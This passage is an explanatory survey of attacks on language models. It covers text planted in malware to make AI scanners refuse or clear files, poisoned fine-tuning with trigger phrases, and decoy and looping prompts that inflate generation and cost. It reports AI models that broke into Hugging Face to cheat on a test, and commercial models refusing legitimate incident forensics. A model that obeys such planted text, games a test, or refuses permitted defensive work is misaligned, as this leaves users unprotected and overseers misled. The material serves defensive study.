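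SentinelLABS says the text is intended to make the model abort, cut short or refuse the analysis. Only the last is a forced refusal. A model that stops because it seems to have run out of memory hasn't judged the request improper, and a shortened analysis might look complete, so counting refusals would miss some of the failures this text could cause. Earlier examples, including a Windows proof of concept that the company Check Point described in 2025, used one block of injected text. The 38 messages may be harder for a model to dismiss because they appear to confirm one another, but SentinelLABS did not test this.

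The findings come from examining the file without running it. VirusTotal's static engines, which inspect files in the same way, still didn't detect the program on 23 June. This doesn't show whether the false messages work, because they wouldn't affect an engine that doesn't use a language model. Apple's rule recognised the file by its hash, a number computed from its exact contents, so text aimed at a model can't prevent the match.

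### GuardBreaker

ESET uses the name GuardBreaker for a comment in a script used against a target in Ukraine. The comment asks for help making a weapon of mass destruction and has no function in the code. ESET announced the finding by the end of August 2026 and published a fuller account on 10 September. It attributes the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that mostly attacks the transport and energy sectors. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* adds that the group has broken into networks and passed selected victims to Sandworm, hackers linked to Russian military intelligence.

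The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program that downloads further malware and that only UAC-0099 uses. In other recent attacks, the group's malware checked whether the computer was running IDA, which analysts use to take programs apart, or Wireshark, which they use to inspect network traffic. The comment fits that pattern, since the group now seems to expect analysts to use language models too.

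GuardBreaker resembles MutedRAG, in which Suo and colleagues also planted an openly dangerous request. ESET classes GuardBreaker as a simple prompt injection, which is right if the model treats GuardBreaker's comment as a request and declines it. If a safeguard classifier blocks the file because of the comment's subject, the attack is closer to Zhang and colleagues' doctored templates.

Fetterman recommends building tools that always treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. A model that follows this rule would describe GuardBreaker's comment as a suspicious feature of the script and keep reading. But a classifier that reacts to the topic may still block the request, even if the tool clearly labels the text as evidence. Stripping comments before analysis would remove this trigger, but it could also remove clues, and it wouldn't help with text stored in a compiled program's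 data, as in macOS.Gaslight.

### How often the text works

None of these discoveries shows that the planted text worked. ESET describes an attempt, SentinelLABS describes what the messages were designed to do, and neither identifies a commercial scanner that the text defeated. Including the text shows only that the attacker expected a model to read the file.

In a study published on 8 October 2026, Fetterman tested 84 samples, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, from four malware families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, which is not an average for all 84 samples. Fetterman calls the effect inconsistent.

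Nor is it a refusal rate. An outcome can favour the attacker because the model refuses or because it wrongly calls the file harmless, and FRUITSHELL's comment openly asks for the second result. Suppose that a model wrongly clears a malicious file in a share *h* of runs and gives no verdict in a share *r*, and that the tool lets through a share *o* of the files without a verdict. If no other check stands in the way, the share of runs in which the malware gets through is

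*h* + *r* × *o*

If planted text steers 35 of 100 runs and all 35 end in a false "harmless" verdict, the malware gets through 35 times. If all 35 end in a refusal, the malware still gets through 35 times if the tool treats a missing verdict as a clean one, but never if the tool holds every such file for a human. If 15 end in false verdicts and 20 in refusals, and the tool lets through half of the unexamined files, the malware gets through 25 times. The same 35% rate can therefore mean a serious security hole or a modest amount of extra work.

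Malware uses a refusal as a means of running unexamined, so the refusal harms the owner of a scanned computer only if the scanner's operator lets the file run. In the retailer's example, by contrast, the shopper loses something as soon as the assistant declines to answer. (A later section discusses whether checks should fail open or fail closed.) If the operator holds the file instead, somebody must look at it. ESET warns that attackers could deliberately steer automated tools towards steps that need human review and exploit the delay.

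The number of samples is a poor measure of how common the technique is. Talos found them with CAIRN, a free toolkit that searches information about files, without downloading or running them, for traces of AI use, including text written to mislead an AI scanner. Searching for this text doesn't show what share of all malware contains it. Several samples can also come from the same operator.

The search shows a weakness in the attack. Fetterman notes that the text must be in plain language for the model to read it, so defenders can read it too and use it as a sign of malware. FRUITSHELL's comment is easy to detect because it is repeated word for word. New wording is harder to catch with a fixed list of phrases, but few legitimate programs contain messages addressed to a malware scanner.

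A model's refusal to analyse a file can be evidence that the file is malicious. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1% of incoming files are malicious, and that a scanner's model refuses to analyse 5% of malicious files but only 0.1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 files, it would refuse 50 malicious and 99 harmless ones, so a refusal would raise the probability that a file is malicious from 1% to about 34%. A tool that treats a refusal as neutral, or worse, as reassuring, may therefore discard useful information.

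ESET's head of AI, Juraj Janosik, told Help Net Security that AI-assisted analysis needs other layers behind it, including sandboxes, reputation systems and human experts, and that some of these are cheaper and more reliable than a complex model. ESET has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells such products, but the advice also fits how the attack works, since a comment that never runs can't change what a program does in a sandbox. SentinelLABS advises makers of analysis tools to be ready to keep hostile content away from the model altogether. That would protect the model but also withhold much of what an analyst wants it to read.

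### Refusals that nobody planted

The clearest case of defenders losing the help of commercial models followed a July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and it involved no planted trigger. OpenAI later said that the intruders were its own models, which were looking for information that would let them cheat on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The intruders left a log of more than 17,000 events, and Hugging Face wanted to use language models to work out what had happened from it.

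Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first sent this material to leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters are public, on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials mentioned in the log from leaving the company's systems.

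Hugging Face didn't name the commercial models at first. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the company had named them in its second report as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". In a passage of that report quoted by the security company PromptArmor, Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards treated reverse-engineering an exploit "the same as launching one". This account is first-hand, but Hugging Face has not published a count of the refused requests, so the size of the problem is unclear.

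A similar report followed in October 2026, after attackers broke into a system run by OpenCode, which makes an open-source programming assistant. Its co-founder Dax Raad wrote on X that leading models had helped with the investigation at first and then begun to refuse, according to SBS News' *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, which cites the American outlet Axios. The refusals reportedly began when the work involved code that might be malicious. The evidence is weaker than for Hugging Face because it consists of one founder's posts and press reports about them, with no record of the requests.

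These refusals are hard to classify because an attacker wrote the material that caused them, but there is no evidence that the attacker wanted a refusal. A forced refusal has to be intended, so these are better described as over-refusal that happens to help an attacker. The usual test for a forced refusal is to remove the added text and ask again, but that doesn't work here because removing the attack commands would leave nothing to investigate.

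They also complicate the evidence on GuardBreaker. If a model declines to analyse UAC-0099's script, either the comment or the malicious code beneath it may be the cause. To attribute the refusal to the comment, a tester has to show that the same model analyses the same script without it.

Cisco Talos argues in a newsletter that security teams should control the safeguards on the models they use and be able to lift some of them temporarily under authorised conditions. It warns that a refusal can slow or halt an automated investigation, and that even a quick handover to a human may give the attacker time to finish. Talos also tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work and found that higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses. It advises teams to measure how often a model gives a usable answer on their own cases before they depend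 on it.

AI companies have a reason not to loosen restrictions for everyone, because a model that explains an exploit to a defender can also explain it to an attacker. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures", and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an incident. Another compromise is to loosen restrictions only for verified defenders, as OpenAI does through its Daybreak Blue programme. OpenCode obtained access to the programme, and according to UA.News' *Incydent w OpenCode Console dotknął 1,4% użytkowników*, Raad said that this access improved the team's ability to investigate.

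A less restricted model should help with genuine attack material, and it may be less likely to stop when it reads GuardBreaker's comment. But it offers no obvious protection against macOS.Gaslight's false error messages or the instruction to report a Hades package as clean, because neither depends on the model's reluctance to discuss dangerous topics.

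## How attacks make a model generate far more than it needs

A model can also fail its users by generating too much. Most resource-consumption attacks on language models work by causing excessive generation, where the model produces far more output than the request needs.

The amplification factor measures the excess. Let *q*, *c* and *a* again be the request, the rest of the input and the attacker's addition. If *T* is the average number of tokens the model generates, the factor is

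*A* = *T*(*q*, *c* + *a*) / *T*(*q*, *c*)

Researchers can also use seconds or dollars in place of tokens. With an output cap of *C* tokens, *A* can't exceed *C* / *T*(*q*, *c*). Under a cap of 16,000 tokens, a reply that normally takes 500 tokens can grow 32-fold, but one that normally takes 4,000 can grow only fourfold.

The formula suits an attack on somebody else's request. If the attacker writes the whole prompt, there is no legitimate *q* to compare it with, so researchers usually divide by the length of the model's replies to ordinary prompts. If the attacker poisons the model, *T* changes, so researchers compare the clean and poisoned models on the same prompt.

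### Long replies, loops and repeated second thoughts

The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts excessive generation into two kinds by what keeps it going. In "overthinking", the output stays relevant to the task and the model still stops by itself, but it adds needless explanation or redundant reasoning. In "unbounded drift", the output is no longer guided by the task, or the model no longer stops normally. Length alone doesn't distinguish the two, and a reply can start as overthinking and turn into drift.

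The survey's idea of overthinking covers both wordy essays and repeated checks of the same sum. Several of the same researchers later made a finer distinction in *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They labelled the output of five open reasoning models by counting "reflection episodes", stretches in which the model checks, revises or restarts an earlier conclusion.

A long reply that ends counts as direct answering if its derivation keeps advancing without episodes of reflection, however many tokens it takes. One to five episodes that help solve the problem count as effective reflection. Reflection is excessive when the model already has a complete candidate answer but keeps reconsidering it, for more than five episodes in all. These episodes repeat the same doubts in different words and add little. A reply counts as a persistent loop if it repeats the same wording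 and runs to the output cap, and its most common short phrase takes up at least twice the share of the text that such phrases take up in normal replies.

The limit of five is a convention, and the researchers sent cases to human review when the count conflicted with how useful the reflection was. The distinction still matters in practice because a program can detect repeated words much more easily than repeated doubts.

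Loops also tend to sustain themselves, so an attacker may only have to start one. According to research collected in the survey, once a model begins to repeat itself, the probability that it will generate the same text again rises quickly. Other work suggests that models repeat text when they are uncertain how to continue.

### From sponge examples to suppressed endings

In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, which are inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. Some hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network takes more energy to process. For language tasks, one method used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined pieces of text and kept the versions that used the most energy or time. Misspellings helped because an unfamiliar word can split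 into many tokens.

Some of these attacks depended on how models were built at the time. Translation systems typically had a separate component for reading the input, which an attacker could overload by packing many tokens into a short text. Current chat models don't have that component. A longer-lasting idea came from 2021 and 2022 attacks on translation software, which made small changes to an input sentence to delay the token that ends the output.

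A simplified calculation shows why that one token matters so much. Suppose that a model ends its reply with the same probability *p* at every step, and that the cap is *C*. The average length is then

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*C*) / *p*

Suppose a model has a fixed probability *p* of producing the end-of-sequence token at each step, and its replies are capped at 16,384 tokens. If *p* is 1/128, the average reply has 128 tokens. Lowering *p* to 1/10,000 raises the average to about 8,060 tokens, and lowering it to one in a million raises it to about 16,250. Real probabilities vary from step to step, but an attacker can still make replies longer by keeping the end-of-sequence token unlikely, without controlling what the model writes.

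Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, treated this as one case of a general search problem. They looked for a string of tokens *x*\* that satisfies

*x*\* ∈ arg min over *x* in *X* of E[ *L*(*c*ₛ ⊕ *x* ⊕ *c*ₑ ⊕ *t*) ]

Here *X* is the set of permitted tokens, *c*ₛ and *c*ₑ are the text before and after the attacker's string, *t* is a target reply, and ⊕ joins pieces of text. The loss *L* is small when the model does what the attacker wants, and E averages it over surrounding texts. The search needs white-box access because it uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to try.

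An attacker could lengthen replies by lowering the probability of the end-of-sequence token, but Geiping and colleagues found it more effective to raise the probability of repeated text. They optimised a 64-token string to make Meta's LLaMA-2 chat model write a short greeting 24 times. Without the attack, replies averaged 128 tokens, and the longest of 50 had 178. With it, they averaged 6,019 tokens, about 47 times as many. When the model always chose the most probable next token, the attack produced an average of 14,613 tokens, or about 114 times as many.

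Repeating the greeting pushed the model out of the usual chat format, after which its output turned to gibberish and kept going. The target text served mainly to move the model away from the kind of reply it had learned to end. Geiping and colleagues note that the test software should have had a stricter output cap. They also used the same search to find strings of 16 tokens that made the model end its reply immediately. This also leaves the user without an answer, but it uses almost no computation.

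### Poisoned fine-tuning and prompts in plain language

Because strings of gibberish are hard to speak aloud to a robot or a car, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether plain requests would work instead in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*. They gave seven models 125 instructions to produce very long output, such as counting to a large number or writing a huge article. The models refused or stopped early, with average lengths under 2,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning, the later training on sample answers, because a model rarely writes much more than the longest answer it saw there.

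An attacker who can add to the fine-tuning data can remove that limit. Gao and colleagues submitted ten examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than a dollar. Nine were ordinary, and the tenth paired a request for repetition with an answer as long as the service allowed. Afterwards, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ran to their cap of 16,384 tokens whenever a test prompt asked them to repeat something. That was about 31 times the average of about 537 tokens that models fine-tuned on ten clean examples produced on the same prompts. The poisoned models repeated the right word but ignored how many times the user had asked for it.

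The poisoned models' other answers hardly changed in length or quality, which makes the poisoning hard to notice. The damage is also limited, since the attack only works when someone asks for repetition. Poisoned examples of long articles, source code or recursive patterns didn't have the same effect, and the resulting outputs averaged only 157 to 1,433 tokens.

An attacker who publishes a whole model has more control. Gao and colleagues trained four open models to run on whenever a harmless-looking phrase appeared in the prompt, by poisoning 1% of the training data and adding a term to the training loss:

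*L*₁ = (1/*K*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ(end of sequence)

The sum covers all *K* positions in the poisoned answer, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the answer ends at position *i*. Minimising *L*₁ makes the answer unlikely to end at any position. Training also keeps the ordinary loss, so that the model behaves normally without the phrase. Replies to prompts with the phrase grew from roughly 90–150 tokens to between 13,658 tokens and the 16,384-token cap. Simply deleting the end marker from the poisoned examples had little effect on three of the four models. Gao and colleagues also used poisoned training to trap agents in endless tool use, which belongs with the attacks on budgets and servers in the next section.

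AutoDoS (2025), which shares several authors with the survey, needs only the ability to send prompts. It expands a request into a tree of related questions, so that a complete answer has to be very long. The prompt is readable text, and the attack doesn't rely on a fault in the model's training. The model generates far too much because it follows the prompt. A 2024 model that tended to give short answers could partly resist such a prompt, but reasoning models give attackers more opportunities.

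### Decoy problems in retrieved text

In the OverThink attack, which Kumar and colleagues described in 2025, the attacker adds a decoy, such as a demanding logic problem, to a web page or document that a retrieval system is likely to fetch. The attacker never sends the model a request. The model works on the decoy in its reasoning tokens and then answers the user's question correctly.

Suppose someone hides a logic problem in a review on the retailer's site. A shopper asks whether a coat is waterproof and gets the right answer after a longer wait. She probably can't see the model's reasoning, so she can't tell that most of it was about the logic problem, and the retailer pays for all of it. MutedRAG, an attack by Suo and colleagues, also plants text in documents the model reads, but it uses dangerous requests to make the model refuse. Unlike those requests, a logic problem contains nothing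 harmful for a safeguard classifier to flag.

The formula for *A* fits this attack exactly, because the user's request stays the same and only the retrieved text changes. The attacker needs to control a document but doesn't need to know the model's parameters. The attack works only if the model takes up the decoy and keeps working on it, and a later comparison of several attacks found that models differ a good deal in this.

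### ThinkTrap's search by query

In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for short prompts that make a commercial model generate very long replies, using only text queries and the lengths of the replies. Searching through text directly is difficult because there is no halfway point between two tokens, and replacing one can change the reply completely. ThinkTrap therefore searches through lists of numbers and converts each candidate into text only to test it.

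Each candidate starts as a list *z* of 20 numbers. Multiplying *z* by a fixed random matrix *A*ᵣ gives a longer list, *E* = *A*ᵣ*z*, which contains an embedding for each of the 20 tokens in a prompt. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, the program only has to search over 20 numbers instead of 81,920. The attacker can't see the target's embeddings, so the program finds the token nearest to each embedding in the published vocabulary of another model. It sends the resulting text to the target and records the length of the reply. After testing a group of candidates, it draws the next group from around those with the longest replies.

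Li and colleagues tested ThinkTrap on eight models in mid-2025, capping replies at 4,096 tokens. On four of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, the search used 10,000 tokens to produce a reply close to that limit. The others took up to 100,000. Each search cost less than 50 cents at the prices of the time. ThinkTrap generally produced longer replies than four rival methods, though a genetic search in the style of sponge examples did better on Llama 3.2 when the budget was very small.

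The small search budget is a reason for concern, but 10,000 tokens covers fewer than three full-length replies, which leaves little room for improvement by trial and error. Unoptimised strings may already have produced long replies on those models. Li and colleagues report lengths as a share of the cap and don't give the length of ordinary replies, so an amplification factor can't be calculated from their results. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* tested five reasoning models, which averaged between 1,184 and 2,120 tokens on ordinary problems. For models like those, reaching a 4,096-token cap would mean a factor of about 2 to 3.5.

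The prompts worked poorly on most other models. Those made for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's output usually produced fewer than 800 tokens on other Llama models and on unrelated newer ones. They worked better on models of different sizes trained on the same DeepSeek data. Li and colleagues infer that the weakness comes from that training and not from the underlying model. An attacker would usually have to run a new search for each target, but the searches are cheap enough that this isn't much of an obstacle.

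### RECUR and the false premise

In *RECUR*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models recheck their answers in a loop. They changed 20 school-level maths problems into questions with false premises, for example by asking why the correct answer is wrong. The model works out the answer, notices that it conflicts with the question, and goes back to check. These questions alone made the reasoning of three open models about 2.6 to 3 times longer.

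The next step uses a quantity that Wang and colleagues call recursive entropy. For a possible next token, it is

(probability of the token) / (entropy of the distribution over the token after it)

Entropy measures uncertainty, so the ratio is high when a token is likely and the one after it would be highly predictable. A token with a probability of 0.9 followed by an entropy of 0.1 scores 9, while one with a probability of 0.5 followed by an entropy of 1 scores 0.5. Wang and colleagues found that the ratio tends to fall during normal reasoning about these questions and to rise as a model approaches a loop. They steered the open models into loops on 20% to 55% of the problems by always choosing the token with the highest ratio.

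This steering requires access to the model's token probabilities. To attack services that don't provide them, Wang and colleagues cut the looping text to about 1,000 tokens and used it as an ordinary prompt. They had noticed that a model given its own earlier reasoning tends to continue in the same way. They tested the 20 prompts on the open models with a context limit of about 16,000 tokens, and on four other model families without adding a limit. They also tested AutoDoS and a modified version of OverThink. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens.

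| Model | No attack | AutoDoS | OverThink, modified | RECUR | RECUR's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 616 | 2,048 | 629 | 5,884 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 521 | 1,885 | 580 | 6,089 | 11.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 1,796 | 4,833 | 1,277 | 7,745 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 553 | 558 | 594 | 5,306 | 9.6 |
| OpenAI o1, medium effort | 425 | 582 | 1,256 | 3,434 | 8.1 |
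| OpenAI o1, high effort | 649 | 1,108 | 3,942 | 6,552 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 752 | 1,320 | 3,735 | 4,461 | 5.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 417 | 332 | 2,271 | 3,226 | 7.7 |

The comparison favours RECUR in some ways. AutoDoS aims to lengthen the visible answer, which these figures don't count. The original OverThink inputs were too long for the test, so Wang and colleagues replaced the surrounding documents with maths problems. This tested the decoys but not their delivery through retrieved material. Even so, the decoys made reasoning three to six times as long on o1, Gemini and Grok, but had almost no effect on the smaller open models. Decoys may work better on more capable models, which can seriously attempt to solve them.

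The token counts behind RECUR's averages also vary widely. One Gemini reply used 64,440 tokens and returned no reasoning text. If the average includes that reply, the other 19 averaged about 1,300 tokens, less than twice the normal length. The main results use a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks the most probable token. At a temperature of 1, a common default that allows more variety, the average on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model dropped from 6,089 tokens to 1,412. Random choices give the model more chances to avoid entering a loop.

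Newer models may resist particular attacks. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, no RECUR prompt made GLM-4.7-Flash loop, and LoopLLM, another attack meant to cause repetition, failed on Qwen3.6-27B. Both models still looped on other inputs. These are fairly small open models, and the commercial models tested by Wang et al. and Li et al. date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would respond.

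### Stopping a runaway reply

An output cap is the simplest defence and the only one that sets a firm limit on the length of a reply, but it doesn't guarantee an answer. If a reasoning model reaches the cap while it is still generating reasoning tokens, the user gets nothing to read, and somebody still pays for those tokens.

The cap is hard to choose because useful replies can also be long. On problems that called for some reflection, the five models in *When Reasoning Goes Astray* averaged between 1,528 and 2,702 tokens, and many individual solutions must have been longer. A cap of 1,000 tokens would cut off much of this work. Yet Li and colleagues found that even caps of that size could be too high for a weak server. They sent ten ThinkTrap prompts a minute to a small model running on four older graphics cards. A cap of 1,024 tokens barely helped, and with a cap of 256 the service still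 slowed badly. Only a cap of 128 kept it stable.

That finding depends on the hardware. Ten replies a minute require about 21 tokens a second if each reply is 128 tokens long, and about 171 if each is 1,024. A data centre can easily supply either rate, but a small organisation running its own model may not find a cap that suits both its server's capacity and the user's task.

Loop detection allows a higher cap because it stops only replies that have begun to repeat themselves. Li and colleagues tested a detector that looks for four-token sequences that recur too often within a moving window. It delayed the collapse of their test service by a few dozen prompts at most, because ThinkTrap's replies repeated the same ideas in different words. The detector should do better against the literal repetition that Gao and colleagues caused by poisoning. However, it had to inspect every reply, which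 slowed the service even before the attack took effect. A strict setting may also stop legitimate repetitive output, such as a long table or generated code.

Some stopping rules use the model's confidence instead of its words, ending the reasoning once the model seems sufficiently sure of its answer. This works well when a model has solved an easy problem and keeps checking it. But RECUR's false premises are meant to keep the model in doubt, so such a rule might not end the reasoning before it reaches the cap. On a hard problem, the rule can also end the reasoning too early, if the model is confident in a wrong answer that one more check would have corrected.

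Developers can also train a model to reason briefly, or state a token budget in the prompt. Shorter reasoning makes ordinary use cheaper, but its effect on accuracy depends on how much the developer shortens it, and accuracy can fall most on hard problems. Systems that give harder questions a larger budget avoid some of that loss, but they also give an attacker a reason to make an easy question look hard. As Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey, most of these methods were developed to save money on normal requests, and few researchers have tested them against an attacker trying to defeat them.

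Zhang and colleagues try to separate useful reasoning from waste while the model is still working. Their tool, RADAR, tracks attention, which is how a model weighs earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. It measures how the model divides that weight between the prompt and its own output, and whether the model gives similar weight to the same words in both places. In one model, that similarity averaged 0.81 for direct answers and 0.71 for effective reflection, compared with 0.39 for loops and 0.12 for excessive reflection.

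RADAR uses such patterns and the number of tokens so far to estimate which of the four labels a reply will end up with. It was right for about 90% of replies. When an attack led to a loop, it often gave a warning well before the repetition began. With LoopLLM prompts, the estimated probability of trouble passed 50% after about 1,000 tokens on average, while repetition began after about 2,140.

When the probability is high enough, the tool adjusts the model's attention towards the normal pattern instead of ending the reply. Across the five models, this reduced the share of attack prompts that ended in a loop from 37.0% to 27.2%. Roughly three-quarters of the loops remained, so a provider would still need a cap. Under lenient marking, accuracy on ordinary problems fell by 0.8 percentage points on one model and rose on the other four. Only someone who runs the model can use the method, because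 it has to read and change the model's internal state.

RADAR also flagged many RECUR prompts that didn't produce a loop. The researchers argue that it correctly detected excessive reflection. In one such reply, GLM-4.7-Flash solved a simple weight problem early on, then kept suggesting that the user had copied the numbers wrongly, and stopped by itself after 2,583 tokens. The user would have lost nothing if that reply had been cut short. But a user who really had copied a number wrongly might have wanted the model to consider it.

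### Hard questions and models that overthink unaided

Suppose a mathematician asks for a proof and the model generates 30,000 reasoning tokens before finding one. The amplification factor is 1, because it compares the same request with and without an attacker's addition, and this request has no addition. Dividing by the length of an average reply, 1,000 tokens, would wrongly give a factor of 30. The reply isn't excessive if the proof needed that much work, but a monitor that flags replies only by their length would treat this user as an attacker.

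The case is less clear if someone sends hard problems only to use up the provider's computing time. Li and colleagues used difficult open-ended questions as one of their comparison methods, and these produced long replies on some models. Each reply may be in proportion to its question. The harm comes from the sender's purpose and the number of requests. This is closer to the old method of flooding a server than to amplification within one reply. With OverThink, by contrast, the reasoning may be in proportion to the decoy, but it is far more than the user's question needs.

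Models also overthink without being attacked. The survey cites work showing that reasoning models can generate long, redundant checks for a sum as simple as 2 + 3. This excessive generation is a defect in the model, as over-refusal is, whereas a forced refusal is the result of an attack. The number of wasted tokens doesn't show whether an attack occurred, because an unprovoked loop can use as many tokens as one an attacker caused.

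If a question has a missing premise, such as a number that the solution needs, a reasoning model may keep looking for a way around the gap. In the attention study, such questions caused loops at least some of the time on all five models, including the two that had resisted other attacks. Writing one takes no optimisation or special access, and a user can do it by accident when copying a homework problem.

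An attacker could create the same situation by deleting a figure from a shared document that other people ask the model about. The definition of *A* above doesn't quite cover this, because the attacker removes material instead of adding it, so *c* + *a* is better read as the material after any change the attacker makes. As with a forced refusal, an investigator would have to trace the change and undo it to tell an attack from an accident.

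## When the harm is the bill and when it is the outage

When an attack makes a reply 40 times longer than necessary, the amplification factor doesn't show who is harmed or how. If the deployer pays by the token and the provider has capacity to spare, users still get their answers but the deployer gets a larger bill, which is called denial of wallet. If the model runs on a small, busy server, the same reply may add little to anyone's bill but delay other users' answers.

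### Correct answers at a much higher price

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly clean case of the first harm. The attack targets agents, which are models that work in a loop of calling a tool, such as a currency converter, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which a tool server describes its functions and returns results. The attacker runs such a server or impersonates an honest one. The attack starts only when the agent calls the tool in the ordinary course of a task.

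The malicious server offers the same functions as the honest one and eventually returns the same result, but the text around them differs. According to the tool's description, the job has several numbered steps, and each call must include a long filler sequence. After each valid call, the server returns a progress notice that directs the agent to the next step. If the model abbreviates the filler, the server returns an error and the model has to try again. After the last step, the server returns the real result, and the agent answers the user's question as usual.

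Because the work is spread over several calls, the output cap on a single reply no longer limits the total. With a cap of *C* tokens and *n* calls, the agent can generate up to *n* × *C*. Zhou and colleagues used a cap of 16,384 tokens and six calls, which allows 98,304. They then searched for wording that would

maximise E[output tokens], subject to P(task succeeds) ≥ *p*ₘᵢₙ

The search started from a hand-written version of the text. A second language model made small edits to it, and the program kept exploring the edits that produced more steps and longer calls.

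Zhou and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and Mistral Large, on 464 queries from two standard collections of tool-use tasks. Under attack, the models averaged between 57,255 and 90,298 output tokens per query. Compared with the same agent using the honest server, the largest increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large on one collection, where the average rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. This was the lowest average under attack in the experiment, and the factor was high because Mistral Large normally used very few tokens. The smallest increase was about 66-fold, for a model that normally used 1,298 tokens and generated 85,037 under attack.

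Zhou and colleagues describe the 658-fold increase as an increase in cost, but it counts only output tokens, and a bill also includes input. Suppose a model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the task begins with 1,000 input tokens, and the agent resends its whole history at full price with each call. If the 57,255 output tokens are spread evenly across six calls, they cost $1.43 and the repeated input costs about $1.04. The total is $2.47, compared with roughly 1.3 cents for the same task without the attack, so the bill grows about 200-fold.

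The models usually completed their tasks despite the attack. Depending on the model and the collection, 76% to 96% of queries both went through the long chain of calls and ended in a correct answer, compared with 84% to 100% completed with the honest server. The first range doesn't count correct answers to queries where the attack failed to cause the long chain, so the gap overstates how many correct answers users lost. An attacker could do considerable damage even without the search, because the hand-written text alone produced 32,853 to 71,032 tokens per query, though it succeeded much less often on most models.

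A user who checks only the final answer would see nothing wrong. Two safeguard classifiers that scanned the complete record of each run flagged less than 3% of the attacked runs, because a long list of filler contains nothing unsafe.

Even this attack affected other users. When the researchers ran an ordinary job on the same eight-processor server, its speed fell by 35% to 66%. The attacked queries, which normally took up less than 1% of the memory for intermediate results, took up 35% to 74% at their peak. On a provider's large shared fleet, that load might be negligible among thousands of other requests, and the bill would be the only harm. These figures come from a simulator with simple one-tool tasks and dummy results, so the figures for real agents could be quite different.

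### When long replies make other people wait

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, found that an attacker who keeps a server busy with endless replies often doesn't slow it down for everybody. Older servers processed requests in fixed batches and accepted no new ones until the longest reply in the batch was complete, so one runaway reply could hold up the whole batch. Modern servers use continuous batching, which updates the batch at every step and lets a waiting request start as soon as any reply ends. A runaway reply occupies one slot for a long time, but short requests keep passing through the others.

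Wang and colleagues put a limit on the delay that one such request should add, on average, to another person's wait for the first token:

extra wait ≤ (time to read the attacker's prompt) / (number of slots)

With 16 slots and a prompt that takes 100 milliseconds to read, that is about 6 milliseconds. The formula doesn't include the length of the attacker's reply. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the researchers made between half and three-quarters of all requests malicious, using LoopLLM to cause repetition. Other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token. Each later token took about 7% longer, because the processor has to read the stored results of every active request at each step.

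The formula assumes that memory is available. On the example server from the background section, fourteen of the long requests would leave about 1.5 gigabytes free. If the next request in the queue is a 16,000-token document, which needs 2.1 gigabytes, it has to wait. Many servers admit requests strictly in order of arrival, so the short requests behind it have to wait too, even though nine of them would fit.

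Requests also use more memory as they run. When memory runs out, the server evicts one request, usually the latest to arrive, and later has to recompute everything that request had generated. The recomputation time grows roughly with the square of the request's length. When memory is nearly full, an attacker can cause an eviction with a few extra tokens.

Wang and colleagues used this to build an attack called Fill and Squeeze, which first fills the server's memory with requests for long replies and then sends short ones to keep the server evicting and recomputing. The attacker can't see how full the memory is, but can estimate it from the pauses between tokens in their own replies, which lengthen as the memory fills. The table shows the average number of seconds ordinary users waited for the first token. ExtendAttack is an existing method that prolongs a model's reasoning. In the two columns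 for existing methods, the attacks were sent at fixed intervals, regardless of how full the server's memory was.

| Model | No attack | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze, plain prompts | Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

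A wait of a minute and a half before the first word is an outage for most purposes, and each run cost the attacker less than a dollar at the prices the researchers assumed. But the table also weakens their claim that earlier attacks hardly affect other users. LoopLLM made the average wait on Qwen3-8B twelve times longer, and on the DeepSeek model ExtendAttack alone did better than Fill and Squeeze with plain prompts. Long replies seriously harm other users only once memory runs out, and these attacks evidently filled it, though they weren't designed to. On SGLang, a serving program that sets memory aside in advance for the output it expects, LoopLLM delayed users of the Gemma model by 267 seconds, compared with 212 for Fill and Squeeze.

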